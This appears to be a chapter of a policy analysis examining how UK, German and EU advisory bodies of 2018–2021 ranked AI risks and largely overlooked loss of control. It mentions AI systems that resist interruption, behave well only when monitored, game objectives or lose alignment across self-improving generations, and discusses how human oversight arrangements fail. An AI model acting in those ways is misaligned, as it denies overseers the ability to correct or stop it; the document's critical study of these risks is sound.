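The review of bias followed in November 2020 and covered policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. According to the two-year review, the main concern of the bias review was that algorithms can obscure who is responsible for a decision. The Centre insisted that an organisation's leaders remain accountable whether an algorithm or a team of people makes the day-to-day decisions. It called for industry standards and professional services to help organisations use algorithms fairly, and for public bodies to be open about using them in significant decisions about people. It preferred to strengthen existing regulators rather than create a single regulator for AI. After the review, it began working with the Cabinet Office on a transparency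 standard for algorithms in the public sector.

The rule that leaders stay accountable suits the cases the Centre had in mind. A bank that learns its lending software is biased can retrain it, replace it or stop using it, and the threat of blame gives the bank a reason to do so. Blame achieves much less when an organisation cannot change what its software does. The members of the public consulted for the review were most concerned that people should be accountable for decisions, with a human involved in making them. They were asking for control over individual decisions, which someone turned down for a job or a loan would naturally put first.

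### How the AI Barometer ranked risks

The government commissioned the two reviews, so their subjects reflect its priorities as much as the Centre's. The *AI Barometer* of June 2020 is better evidence of the Centre's own view. The Centre presented it as a "system-wide view" of AI and data in the UK and an analysis of the most pressing opportunities and risks. The Centre also explained its method in unusual detail, so readers can trace how a risk reached the top of the list or was left off it.

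The Centre began by choosing five sectors: criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. It wanted variety, including in how much personal data each sector used. Staff then reviewed the policy and research literature, interviewed experts and listed the risks for each sector. They tried to include every credible risk, stated each in a sentence or two, and tied it to how people used AI in a particular setting, such as policing. In health, they looked only at technologies already in large-scale use and left out "AI clinicians" and automated surgery, which would have given AI systems considerably more independence.

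For each sector, the Centre recruited a panel of about 25 to 30 specialists from government, regulators, industry, universities and civil society. More than 100 experts took part overall. Some 17 to 20 members of each panel completed two online surveys that used pairwise comparison, presenting two risk statements at a time. One survey asked which risk was more likely over the next three years, and the other asked which would have more impact over that period. If two risks seemed equally likely, perhaps because both were already happening, panellists were to choose the one whose impact would come sooner. People find it easier to compare two risks than to score each out of ten, and software can combine their choices into a single ranking.

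The panellists made over 4,700 such judgements, and their answers were fairly consistent. The ten surveys had an average reliability of 0.77, where 0.7 counts as good. The Centre then multiplied each risk's likelihood score by its impact score to find the top five in each sector. It also held a workshop for each panel afterwards, where discussion of risks focused on three that had scored highly on both measures.

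Across the sectors, the most prominent risks were algorithmic bias, a lack of explainability, regulators without enough resources, failures of consent and a loss of public trust. The table gives the top risk in each sector and the statement on the full list that comes closest to describing loss of control.

| Sector | Risk statements | Top risk, likelihood and impact combined | Closest statement to loss of control |
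|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 26 | Facial recognition erodes privacy in public places | People do not sufficiently oversee algorithmic decisions |
| Financial services | 24, one of them a repeat | Algorithmic bias | Trading or pricing algorithms collude without their operators necessarily planning it |
| Health and social care | 30 | Cyberattacks with a higher impact | Professionals follow algorithms in place of their own judgement |
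| Digital and social media | 22 | Political micro-targeting | None |
| Energy and utilities | 21 | Regulators lack resources | "Black-box" algorithms disrupt the system in ways that are hard to predict and monitor |

None of the 123 statements describes a loss of control. Two use the word "autonomy", both times for the autonomy of people. They may lose some of it to manipulative content or to a chatbot they mistake for a human adviser. "Control" always refers to data. The examples in the Centre's "AI Safety" category were unsafe driverless cars, market crashes caused by trading algorithms, facial recognition that fails in poor light and more damaging cyberattacks.

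Some statements come close. In one example from the energy list, an AI system designed to maximise financial returns withholds power at certain times so that shortages push up the price. Like the cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward, it pursues its objective in a way that harms the people it is meant to serve. But the energy system's owner may be delighted with the result and could presumably switch it off. The finance list includes sudden crashes caused by automated trading, which most traders do not want. That statement is about the damage, however, and does not suggest that people would be unable to halt the algorithms.

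The lists also include much of what the International AI Safety Report later called passive loss of control. Excessive trust in algorithms and the loss of professional skills both appear in the lists for criminal justice, finance and health. The justice panel judged these risks fairly unlikely but serious, and CDEI included them among the risks that needed contingency planning. It did not consider what would happen if the same dependence developed in every sector at once, and no police force, bank or hospital could easily return to doing the work by hand.

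The *Barometer* treated one highly autonomous system entirely as good news. In a case study, it describes how Google handed the cooling of its data centres to an AI system that predicts the effects of possible actions, using readings taken every five minutes. Engineers had previously needed to supervise the process, and Google reported using 40 per cent less energy for cooling. The saving was real and the danger probably small, but the energy chapter lists the removal of human supervision under opportunities and does not discuss how engineers would step back in.

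### Why loss of control could not reach the top

The method is part of the explanation. In an invented example, the finance panel considers four risks: customers not realising that their adviser is a chatbot, biased credit decisions, a sudden market crash caused by trading algorithms, and loss of control over a general-purpose AI system used by businesses of every kind.

Under the Centre's procedure, the fourth risk would probably not reach the panel. It does not come from anything particular to finance, policing, health, social media or energy, so staff compiling risks sector by sector would have no obvious place to put it. If it was not on the list, panellists could not compare it with other risks or choose it over them. Panellists who noticed the gap could raise it in the workshop, but the Centre could not add a statement once a survey had started.

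Suppose someone puts it on the finance list anyway. Four risks make six pairs, and each risk appears in three. Panellists agree that loss of control would be by far the worst of the four, and they think it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in the next three years and a one-in-five chance over the next thirty. The survey covers only three years, so the second figure doesn't affect their answers. If a risk's score is the number of comparisons it wins, the results might look like this.

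| Risk | Wins on likelihood | Wins on impact | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised chatbot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased credit decisions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Market crash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The worst outcome on the list ties for last place with the most trivial one. The Centre's software used a more sophisticated statistical model and a scale from 0 to 100, but the problem is the same. The Centre warned that a score of 0 meant only that panellists had most consistently picked a risk as the lowest, not that it had no likelihood. But multiplying by 0 gives the same result as if the risk were impossible.

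Rankings also don't show how much the risks differ. As a hypothetical example, if the panellists thought loss of control was 100,000 times as harmful as biased credit decisions and had a one in a thousand chance of happening within three years, its expected harm over that period would be at least 100 times as great. They could not have expressed this, because each comparison records which risk wins but not by how much. Many experts in 2020 would have put the probability far lower, but the method would have given the same result whether they were right or wrong.

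Some high-impact risks in the survey similarly dropped out of the top five once likelihood was included. On impact alone, the justice panel ranked insufficient human oversight second, the finance panel ranked new interdependencies between markets and institutions fourth, and the energy panel ranked the lack of explainability and predictability fifth. All three concern systems whose behaviour people might fail to monitor or foresee. The workshops concentrated on risks that had scored highly on both impact and likelihood.

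CDEI had good reasons to set a time limit and list risks by sector. Without the limit, one panellist might have been thinking of next year and another of the next century, making their answers impossible to combine. Regulators work by sector, so they could use a list for each one. For deciding what to fix first in policing or banking, the *Barometer* was probably better than most similar official exercises. But the results were described as a view of the whole system, so a minister could easily have assumed that experts had considered any missing risk and found it unimportant. CDEI acknowledged that it had concentrated on the near future, and said that a new "Futures function" would work on longer-term issues from 2020.

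### Growth without a statute

By the time Taylor's term ended in July 2021, the Centre had grown from 3 staff to 46 and published twelve reports. Its annual budget had risen from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. The two-year review gives these figures and lists three priorities for the following year: data sharing, responsible innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance (ways for outsiders to check whether an AI system is fair, safe and lawful). The Centre was also helping the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for its use of AI.

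The review does not mention the Futures function. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since the Centre advised on the NHS contact-tracing app and spent six months studying how organisations were using AI and data against COVID-19. But a lack of staff was no longer a convincing explanation by 2021, when three people working on long-term questions would have been about one in fifteen of the Centre's staff. Assurance work could in principle have led the Centre to long-term questions too, because anyone who certifies that a system is safe has to decide what "safe" includes, but in 2021 the Centre was still working out which assurance methods it could borrow from other industries.

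The review also does not mention the Centre's legal status. In June 2018 DCMS promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible" and called this critical to its independence and authority. By November the government was promising to do so at the earliest appropriate opportunity, after an initial phase and if it could find time in Parliament. SCL's report of the launch mistakenly described the Centre as already statutory. It was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. The government closed the Centre's board in 2023.

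A statute might have mattered especially for loss of control. DCMS had suggested that the Centre might eventually need the power to request information from businesses, regulators and government departments. People harmed by a biased recruitment tool can complain, and journalists or researchers can often test the tool from outside. But early signs that an advanced system resists correction are more likely to appear inside the company developing it, before anyone else can use it, so an advisory body without the power to request this evidence depends on what companies choose to tell it.

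## Germany's Data Ethics Commission, 2018 to 2019

In their early 2018 coalition agreement, Germany's Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats promised to set up a Data Ethics Commission. They wanted a framework within a year for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation. In a passage quoted by the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community, the parties hoped that answering questions of data ethics would "add impetus to the process of digital evolution" and help settle social conflicts over data policy. The government appointed the commission's members in July 2018 and received their Opinion on 23 October 2019.

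The interior and justice ministries sponsored the Commission, while the economics, research and labour ministries were writing the national AI strategy. In November 2018 the government told members of parliament that this strategy was based on "weak" AI, which concentrates on solving concrete practical problems (Deutscher Bundestag, *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, 2018). "Strong" AI usually means a machine whose intelligence equals a person's. The government's definition did not bind the Commission, but it is good evidence of how the government, which wrote the Commission's questions, understood AI.

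### Sixteen members, five of them law professors

Five of the sixteen members were professors of law, including the co-chair Christiane Wendehorst. Two ran data protection authorities, one led the Federation of German Industries, and one led the national federation of consumer organisations. The Commission also included two professors of ethics, a professor of Christian media studies, a software engineer, the founder of a data science company and an official of the European Commission. Only one member, Wolfgang Wahlster, held a chair in AI, and he also headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Ignorance of AI is therefore a poor explanation for what the Commission left out.

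Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, described serving on the Commission in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), the journal of a German association of computer professionals. She wrote that, despite the Commission's name, few members had thorough training in ethics. Lawyers outnumbered the other disciplines, which she thought suited the task, and people who worked mainly with information technology were a much smaller group. The members met for at least two days a month, unpaid and on top of their jobs. The one-year deadline left them little time to get used to each other's vocabulary, and the same word could mean quite different things to different members.

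The commission's members agreed quickly on abstract principles but disagreed when they turned to details. To make progress, they worked through scenarios on themes they had chosen together. They adopted every recommendation by consensus. Both methods probably favoured familiar harms, because a scenario has to describe a use of technology that every member can picture, and consensus lets any member block a recommendation that sounds speculative.

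### From three groups of questions to two

The government's guiding questions, dated 5 June 2018, came in three groups: algorithm-based forecasts and decisions, artificial intelligence, and data. The Data Ethics Commission reorganised the work under two headings, data and algorithmic systems, so AI no longer had its own. The executive summary of its Opinion explains that the Commission considered AI "merely one among many possible variants of an algorithmic system", which had much in common with the others ethically and legally. The first 35 recommendations deal with data and the remaining 40 with algorithmic systems.

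The Opinion defines AI as a collective term for technologies, and their applications, that use digital methods on the basis of potentially very large and varied datasets. *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, quotes this definition. It starts from data, as the academic definition of data ethics did three years earlier.

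Merging the groups had an advantage. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a table that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. A clerk could do the sum on paper and few people would call it AI, but an applicant would lose the loan because of an unfair table just as surely as because of an unfair neural network. A law that covered only AI would miss the table and give lenders a reason to replace a learning system with a cruder formula to escape the rules. The Commission saw this risk in liability law too, and warned against limiting any reform to narrow technical categories such as machine learning or AI.

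The broad heading also encouraged members to look beyond the code to the people and procedures around it. Hansen's example is a spam filter. Most people don't know how their filter works, but they can use it safely because it moves suspect messages to a folder they can check from time to time. Good procedures can make up for software that its users don't understand. But this works only because the filter's mistakes are easy to find and undo, and because the filter doesn't stop its owner from undoing them.

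By choosing such a broad category, the Commission gave up the one heading under which it would have had to explain what sets AI apart. A system that learns may behave in ways that nobody specified, and may keep changing after it has been tested. A system that pursues a goal chooses its own steps, and its operators' attempts to stop it may become another obstacle to get around. A table of points neither learns nor pursues a goal. AI does raise much the same questions as other software about fairness, explanation and compensation, which lawyers would naturally ask about first. But whether the operator can still correct the system is a question that hardly arises with a table of points, so it is easy to miss when the category is broad enough to include one.

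### How much of the decision a person still makes

The Data Ethics Commission divided decisions into three types according to the tasks that people and machines perform. A loan application illustrates all three. In an algorithm-based decision, a loan officer reads the software's score alongside the applicant's payslips and decides for herself. In an algorithm-driven decision, she still signs the letter, but the score leaves her little choice, perhaps because she must justify every departure from it to her manager. In an algorithm-determined decision, the software rejects the application and sends the letter itself.

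The category of algorithm-driven decisions was the most useful of these. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that software makes entirely on its own, so a bank might avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off. The Commission wanted additional protection for people affected by algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions, because software can influence these decisions nearly as much as fully automated ones. Such protection would suit cases like the child welfare software in Allegheny County.

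However, the types cover only control over individual decisions. An automatic parking fine is algorithm-determined because no person makes the decision, and so is every step taken by a system that runs a factory for a month without anyone approving its choices. The classification does not cover how far a system can choose its own methods, or whether someone can interrupt it while it is running.

### The criticality pyramid

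The Commission's best-known proposal links the strictness of regulation to a system's "criticality", or potential for harm. An assessor would consider how likely and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the damage to each person, the number of people affected and the harm to society. Likelihood depends partly on the algorithm's role in the decision, the complexity of the decision and whether anyone can reverse its effects. The assessor would also consider whether the state or a company operates the system and, for a company, how much market power it has.

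| Level | Potential for harm | Measures the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the quality rules that apply to any product |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, and checks by regulators after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Level 2 measures, and possibly a licence before use |
| 4 | Serious | Level 3 measures, and possibly publication of the data and weightings used and a live connection for regulators |
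| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

These criteria gave assessors more scope to consider rare disasters than the three-year comparisons in the UK Centre's *AI Barometer*, published a few months later. The German summary sets no time limit and states that harm to society "may go well beyond a straightforward summation" of harms to individuals. But it gives no formula for combining likelihood and severity, so two assessors could reach different levels from the same facts.

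A vending machine is an easy case. At worst it keeps a customer's money and delivers nothing, so it belongs at Level 1.

A credit score could fall at several levels. It might be at Level 2 if a small lender treats it as one factor among many and reviews refusals on request. If most banks and landlords in the country rely on the same formula, a mistake can shut someone out of both a loan and a home, and the formula's owner has great market power. That would justify Level 3 or even 4. The software is the same in both cases, which is a good argument for judging a system by its use.

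An autonomous weapon that selects and attacks people would almost certainly be at Level 5, since it threatens life and its effects are irreversible. A government might use the option of a partial ban to keep systems that only shoot down incoming missiles. But the Commission's summary does not discuss weapons, and neither of the ministries that sponsored the Commission was responsible for defence. The government told parliament in November 2018 that the defence ministry was studying AI but had no separate strategy for it.

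A general-purpose model has no obvious place in the pyramid, because the levels are for "applications" and the Commission wanted assessors to consider software together with the people and surroundings involved. One customer may use the model to write birthday greetings, while a bank uses it to sort loan applications and a hospital to summarise patients' records. If regulators rate each use separately, they may never assess the model itself, although often only its developer can correct it. If they rate the model by its most dangerous plausible use, they may require a licence for a product that writes birthday greetings, or ban it.

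Rating each use separately also misses failures that many uses have in common. Suppose a model has 1,000 uses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one and almost no chance of hundreds. If they all stem from one flaw in the model, the chance of any failure is only 1 in 10,000, but all 1,000 uses fail together. An assessor who examines a single use finds the same 1 in 10,000 risk in both cases. The Commission's remark about harm to society would justify treating the shared flaw as much more serious, but its procedure assigns nobody to look for one. Loss of control over a widely used model would be an extreme case.

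The gap is easy to understand, because the public had little experience of general-purpose models in 2019. By January 2024 it was plain to the Commission's co-chair, Wendehorst. Her *Datenethikkommission revisited* (2024) placed general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a separate "generality" risk, beside the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. She thought newer developments had overtaken almost all the Commission's recommendations, which were either complete or needed substantial rewording. She argued that an update would need a largely new mandate and some new members, with additional expertise mainly from the social sciences. Her suggested themes included digitalisation and democracy, and Europe's path in a global context, but not the control of advanced AI.

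### Bitkom's criticism

German industry complained that the Commission wanted to regulate too much. On the day the Opinion came out, the internet industry association eco (2019) said that some of the demands went well beyond what was reasonable and that a regulation on algorithms would slow digitalisation. Bitkom (2020), which represents the wider digital industry, published a detailed response the following April. Bitkom welcomed many of the recommendations on data, including the rejection of "data ownership", but found the treatment of algorithms very worrying.

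Bitkom objected mainly that the Commission treated algorithms as risky in themselves, and therefore in need of broad regulation, rather than focusing on where and how people used them. The Commission had accepted in principle that use was what mattered, but according to Bitkom, its definition of a risk-based approach made that principle ineffective. Bitkom argued that nobody would trust digital technology more if even the algorithm in a drinks machine counted as potentially harmful. It also feared that general rules would create useless bureaucracy and undermine the government's AI strategy. It thought the Opinion had neglected the benefits of AI in a country where fear already dominated the debate.

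The complaint about the drinks machine is weak because the Commission wanted no special measures at Level 1. Wendehorst later stressed how large this "green area" was. In her slides for IRDT (2021), an institute for law and digitalisation at the University of Trier, she wrote that there is "no need for any regulation" of most algorithmic systems. The Commission also had a reason to begin with all algorithms, because a system can cause injury or discrimination without using AI or personal data, and someone has to consider the potential for harm before calling that potential negligible. The Commission shared some of industry's worries and warned that overly rigid laws could hold back German companies.

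Bitkom had a stronger case about bureaucracy. Someone would have to sort systems into levels and justify the result, and a company with hundreds of small programs might spend a lot of time showing they were harmless. How much time would depend on the assessment scheme, which the Commission left to legislators.

The Commission and Bitkom agreed that the danger of an algorithm depends mainly on its use. Following Bitkom's advice would have moved the Commission even further from examining what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. Bitkom's response uses the word *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control), but it refers to people's fear of losing control over their data. Bitkom attributed that fear partly to data breaches and proposed more openness from companies and better-equipped data protection authorities.

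### Autonomy and strong AI

None of the Commission's 75 recommendations mentions strong AI or superintelligence. Members may still have discussed them, since the recommendations include only what all sixteen could accept. The Commission did note that debates about algorithms often centre on handing over increasingly complex tasks to "autonomous" systems (the quotation marks are the Commission's). Its recommendations on autonomous systems are mostly about who pays for damage.

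The Commission rejected proposals to give highly autonomous systems legal personality, which would have made the systems themselves liable. The members found the idea ethically indefensible if it rested on a supposed equivalence between people and machines, and thought it solved none of the problems if it only meant inventing a new kind of company. They preferred to hold the operator responsible, arguing that a bank that uses an autonomous system to check customers' credit should be at least as liable as it would be for an employee doing the same work. The comparison is sensible for compensation, but a bank can give an employee new instructions or take her off the job. The Commission did not discuss autonomous systems that a bank might be unable to correct or remove in this way.

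The Commission came closer to the question of control when it recommended that systems that enforce the law automatically let a person override them in particular cases. For instance, a car that physically cannot exceed the speed limit might need an exception for a driver taking someone to hospital. This override protects people from a machine that does what the state intended, whereas in a loss of control the machine acts against its operators' intentions. The same override might help in both situations if it still worked. But the Commission's proposed risk assessments for Level 2 and above, which would cover privacy, bodily integrity, property and discrimination, among other things, would not specifically cover whether the operator could stop the system.

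The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), a standing body separate from the Commission, addressed strong AI directly when it presented its opinion on humans and machines in March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. At the press conference, the council said that there could not be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to a human being's, and that future machines could not act with intention in the full sense. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin explained this position, starting with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that what an observer sees from outside can never be the intention, because an intention contains the thing intended, while an observed event is complete in itself.

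The remark does not distinguish machines from people as clearly as the council's answer requires. Someone examining a human brain from outside also sees only events, yet people have intentions. An argument against machine intention must therefore rest on another difference between brains and computers.

Even if the council was right about intention, people might not be able to keep control of AI. The systems in the "kill switch" research that British MPs heard about in 2016 could learn to resist interruption without having intentions in the full sense or intelligence equal to a person's. The council's opinion then examined AI in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

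## The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 to 2020: how long-term concerns were edited

Germany's Data Ethics Commission made no recommendation on strong AI and left no public record of any argument about it. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, by contrast, admitted in its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 that its members could not agree about long-term risks. It published the final version in April 2019. Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members debated artificial general intelligence until the last hour of the last meeting before they adopted the text.

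### Fifty-two members and nine months

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and to make recommendations on policy and investment to EU institutions and member states. It chose 52 experts from 28 countries, 44 per cent of them women. They had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them. Smuha notes that another of the Commission's expert groups, which also had nine months to work, had only nine members.

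The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists 51 members with their affiliations. By affiliation, 23 came from business, including trade associations, two investors, a consultant, and companies such as Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus. Another 18 came from universities and research institutes, 7 from consumer, trade union and other civil society groups, and 3 worked for or advised public authorities. The members included Floridi and Hasselbalch, who had both written about what data ethics means. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was also a member, but the draft lists him under his investment firm.

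The glossary in the group's draft describes AI as systems that act to achieve a goal, as the European Commission's 2018 definition does, whereas the German commission started from data. The draft also discusses control at greater length than anything the British or German bodies published.

The executive summary also takes it as "given", without offering evidence, that AI's benefits outweigh its risks on the whole. The group's central idea was "trustworthy AI", which in the draft meant AI that respects rights, laws and ethical principles and is technically robust. The group wanted trustworthy AI partly because people who distrust AI would be slow to adopt it.

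### What changed between December and April

Long-term risk came last in the draft's list of five "critical concerns". The other four were identifying people without their consent, covert AI systems that people may mistake for humans, large-scale scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence placed all five in the first chapter, straight after the ethical principles, and noted that members disagreed about how much of a concern each was. In a second note, the group called the passage on longer-term concerns "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

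The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Avin and Belfield wrote *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* on behalf of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. The consultation did not settle the members' disagreement, because the public was just as divided. Smuha calls the disagreement over AGI and "artificial moral agents" the most blatant example of conflicting comments.

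The final Guidelines moved the critical concerns from the first chapter to a closing section after the practical checklist, alongside examples of the good AI could do. A reader who wanted only the principles and requirements could stop before reaching the concerns.

The passage on autonomous weapons changed little. Both versions describe the danger of an uncontrollable arms race and of military settings where people have given up nearly all control. Both support the European Parliament's September 2018 call for a common and legally binding position. The passage became tougher because the group removed a sentence suggesting that such weapons might reduce collateral damage, for instance by sparing children.

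The final text is weaker than the draft on citizen scoring. The draft's chapter on fundamental rights included a rule that governments should "never" subject citizens to systematic scoring. The final text omits this rule. It still lists scoring among the critical concerns, but allows it where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair.

The passage on longer-term concerns changed most.

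| Point | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, all named in the main text | Named only in a footnote, along with superintelligence and "transformative AI" |
| Explanation of the danger | A footnote on each example | None |
| Likelihood and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm in some cases very high | High impact, uncertain development |
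| Disagreement | A note that members had not agreed | A remark in the footnote that many people consider the examples unrealistic |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in view and invest in reducing uncertainty about them | Keep the concerns in view and assess them regularly |

The most important loss was the draft's footnote on AGI. It warned that AGI which designs its own successors without supervision might "lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had built those values in, because nothing guarantees that each generation will pass them on. If each generation had a hypothetical 99 per cent chance of preserving its designers' goals, independently of the others, the goals would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations. Testing each successor would improve the odds if people could still understand what they were testing.

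Without the footnote, the final text refers to long-term concerns but no longer explains how people might lose control. The European Parliament had made a similar cut to its recital on superhuman AI two years earlier. The group also replaced the call to invest resources with a call for regular assessments, without saying who should carry them out or how often.

According to a footnote in Smuha's article, members widely accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing but disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were such risks at all. This largely explains the final passage, which resembles a compromise between those positions, with the assessments in the main text and the disputed examples in a footnote.

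The draft's choice of examples probably made agreement harder. It grouped self-improving AGI with artificial consciousness, which it described as a possible source of large amounts of suffering, and with machines that form and act on their own moral judgements. A member who found conscious machines fanciful had an easy reason to reject the whole passage. The group could have discussed loss of control over self-improving AGI without raising the other two topics.

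### From ten requirements to seven

The main practical content of the Guidelines is a list of requirements for trustworthy AI. The draft listed ten alphabetically to show that they were equally important. In the final text, the group merged eight of them into four pairs and added one on society and the environment.

| Final requirement | What it includes | Heading in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
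| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fall-back plans, accuracy, reliability | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality of data, access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving those affected | Design for all; non-discrimination |
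| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | None |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

After the merger, "governance of AI autonomy" no longer had its own heading. Under that heading, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had asked for more testing and stricter governance as a system's autonomy increased, and for systems to keep behaving as intended when they received less feedback. Its draft checklist included questions about the ways a system might not rely on human oversight and whether a self-learning system had a "stop button". The merged heading, "Human agency and oversight", is less about the system than about the people around it, who need to be informed, able to make choices and free to overrule a recommendation.

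Some of the draft's technical suggestions are also relevant to control. One was to set limits on a system's behaviour and have a separate process monitor compliance, so that the system is not the only check on itself. Another was a mechanism for safe shutdown, mainly in case of cyberattacks. An engineer worried about loss of control would want both, though the group did not propose them for that reason.

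### Three forms of human oversight

The final Guidelines describe three forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor it in operation. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

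The Guidelines concede that keeping a human in the loop, with a person able to intervene in every decision, is often neither possible nor desirable. Suppose a health insurer uses software to decide 10,000 claims for medicines a day and has a clerk approve each decision. At two minutes a claim, this would take 42 clerks working eight-hour days, and the insurer would gain little from the software. Ten clerks would have less than half a minute for each claim and would probably approve nearly everything.

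The insurer might instead put a human on the loop, with a supervisor watching the rate of refusals, the number of successful appeals and any differences between groups of patients. The insurer's directors would be in command if they could restrict the software to simple claims or withdraw it, and people would catch different failures under each of the three arrangements.

| Failure | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human in command |
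|---|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly refuses one claim | Likely to catch it, if the clerk has time to read the claim | Unlikely, unless it is part of a pattern | Unlikely |
| Refusals creep up as the software learns from new claims | May miss it, since each refusal looks plausible | Likely, if the supervisor tracks the right figures | Only after someone reports it |
| The insurer starts using the software to detect fraud, which it does badly | May notice errors but cannot change the policy | May notice errors but cannot change the policy | Can end the new use |
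| The software behaves well when monitored and differently at other times | Only if it cannot act without approval and the clerk can recognise a harmful action | Unlikely, because the monitoring shows good behaviour | Can refuse to adopt it, but withdrawing it later requires a shutdown that works |

Ordinary claims software is very unlikely to behave as in the last row, but the row matters for more capable systems. None of the three arrangements deals with it reliably, because each gives a person the authority to intervene and assumes that the intervention will work. The "kill switch" research that British MPs had heard about in 2016 examined that assumption.

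Keeping a human in the loop comes closest to an answer, since a system that cannot act without permission has few ways to resist. But it is also the most expensive arrangement and gets harder to maintain as systems become faster and do more. A human in command has the most power before anyone switches the system on. To use that power well, that person would need evidence of how the system reacts when people try to change or stop it, which a description of who is in charge does not provide.

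The Guidelines call for more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight. The rule is sensible, but it sets no minimum level of human control below which nobody should use a system.

### Metzinger's account of the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the group. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion article published just after the Guidelines came out, he wrote that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had spent months developing "red lines", non-negotiable rules about what nobody should do with AI in Europe. They wanted to rule out lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

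Metzinger wrote that the group's chair first asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with other members who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on deleting the phrase "red lines". He said the group cut three of the lines and watered down the rest into "critical concerns".

The public documents support parts of this. In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) listed red lines among the things the Guidelines should contain and said that no non-negotiable ones remained. This was before publication, on the last day of the group's final meeting on the text. The flat rule against scoring by governments also disappeared, which fits his account. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) provides a little more support. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about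 AI risk, helped Metzinger with some passages late in the process, but none of them reached the final version.

But the December draft already uses "critical concerns" and not "red lines". If the group removed "red lines", it did so before it published anything, so comparing the two public versions cannot show who asked for the change or why. The draft also has no separate entry on AI that people cannot understand or control. The closest passages cover weapons and self-improving AGI. *No red lines*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members and blames industry in its headline. Only the group's internal drafts and minutes could show how much each faction contributed.

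There were also reasonable grounds to oppose the third line as Metzinger described it. The draft called explaining the behaviour of neural networks an open challenge, and gave the example of a small change in the data that leads a system to confuse a school bus with an ostrich. Taken literally, a ban on AI that people do not understand could have covered most image recognition in use at the time. A ban on systems that their operators cannot reliably stop would have been easier to defend, and would have had little effect on companies in 2019, when few of them wanted to sell such systems.

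The final text kept a weaker limit. It states that some rights are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the use of the system "should not proceed in that form". This could in principle rule out an uncontrollable system, but it leaves the developer to decide whether its own product breaches this limit. A list of banned uses would have let outsiders check.

### The charge of ethics washing

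Metzinger called the Guidelines a case of "ethics washing". In a Paris speech to university leaders, reported by Times Higher Education, he used the term for cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. In his slides he described the Guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated", and he counted only four ethicists among the 52 members. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

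Metzinger also objected to the central idea of trustworthy AI, arguing that machines cannot be trustworthy because only people can. AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers had criticised the draft's use of the same term in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The final Guidelines apply the term to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology around a system, which resolves the logical objection. The commercial purpose remained, but Metzinger did not object to commerce as such. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine about higher education, he called the basic European idea exactly right and explained how trustworthy technology could become a selling point against American and Chinese rivals.

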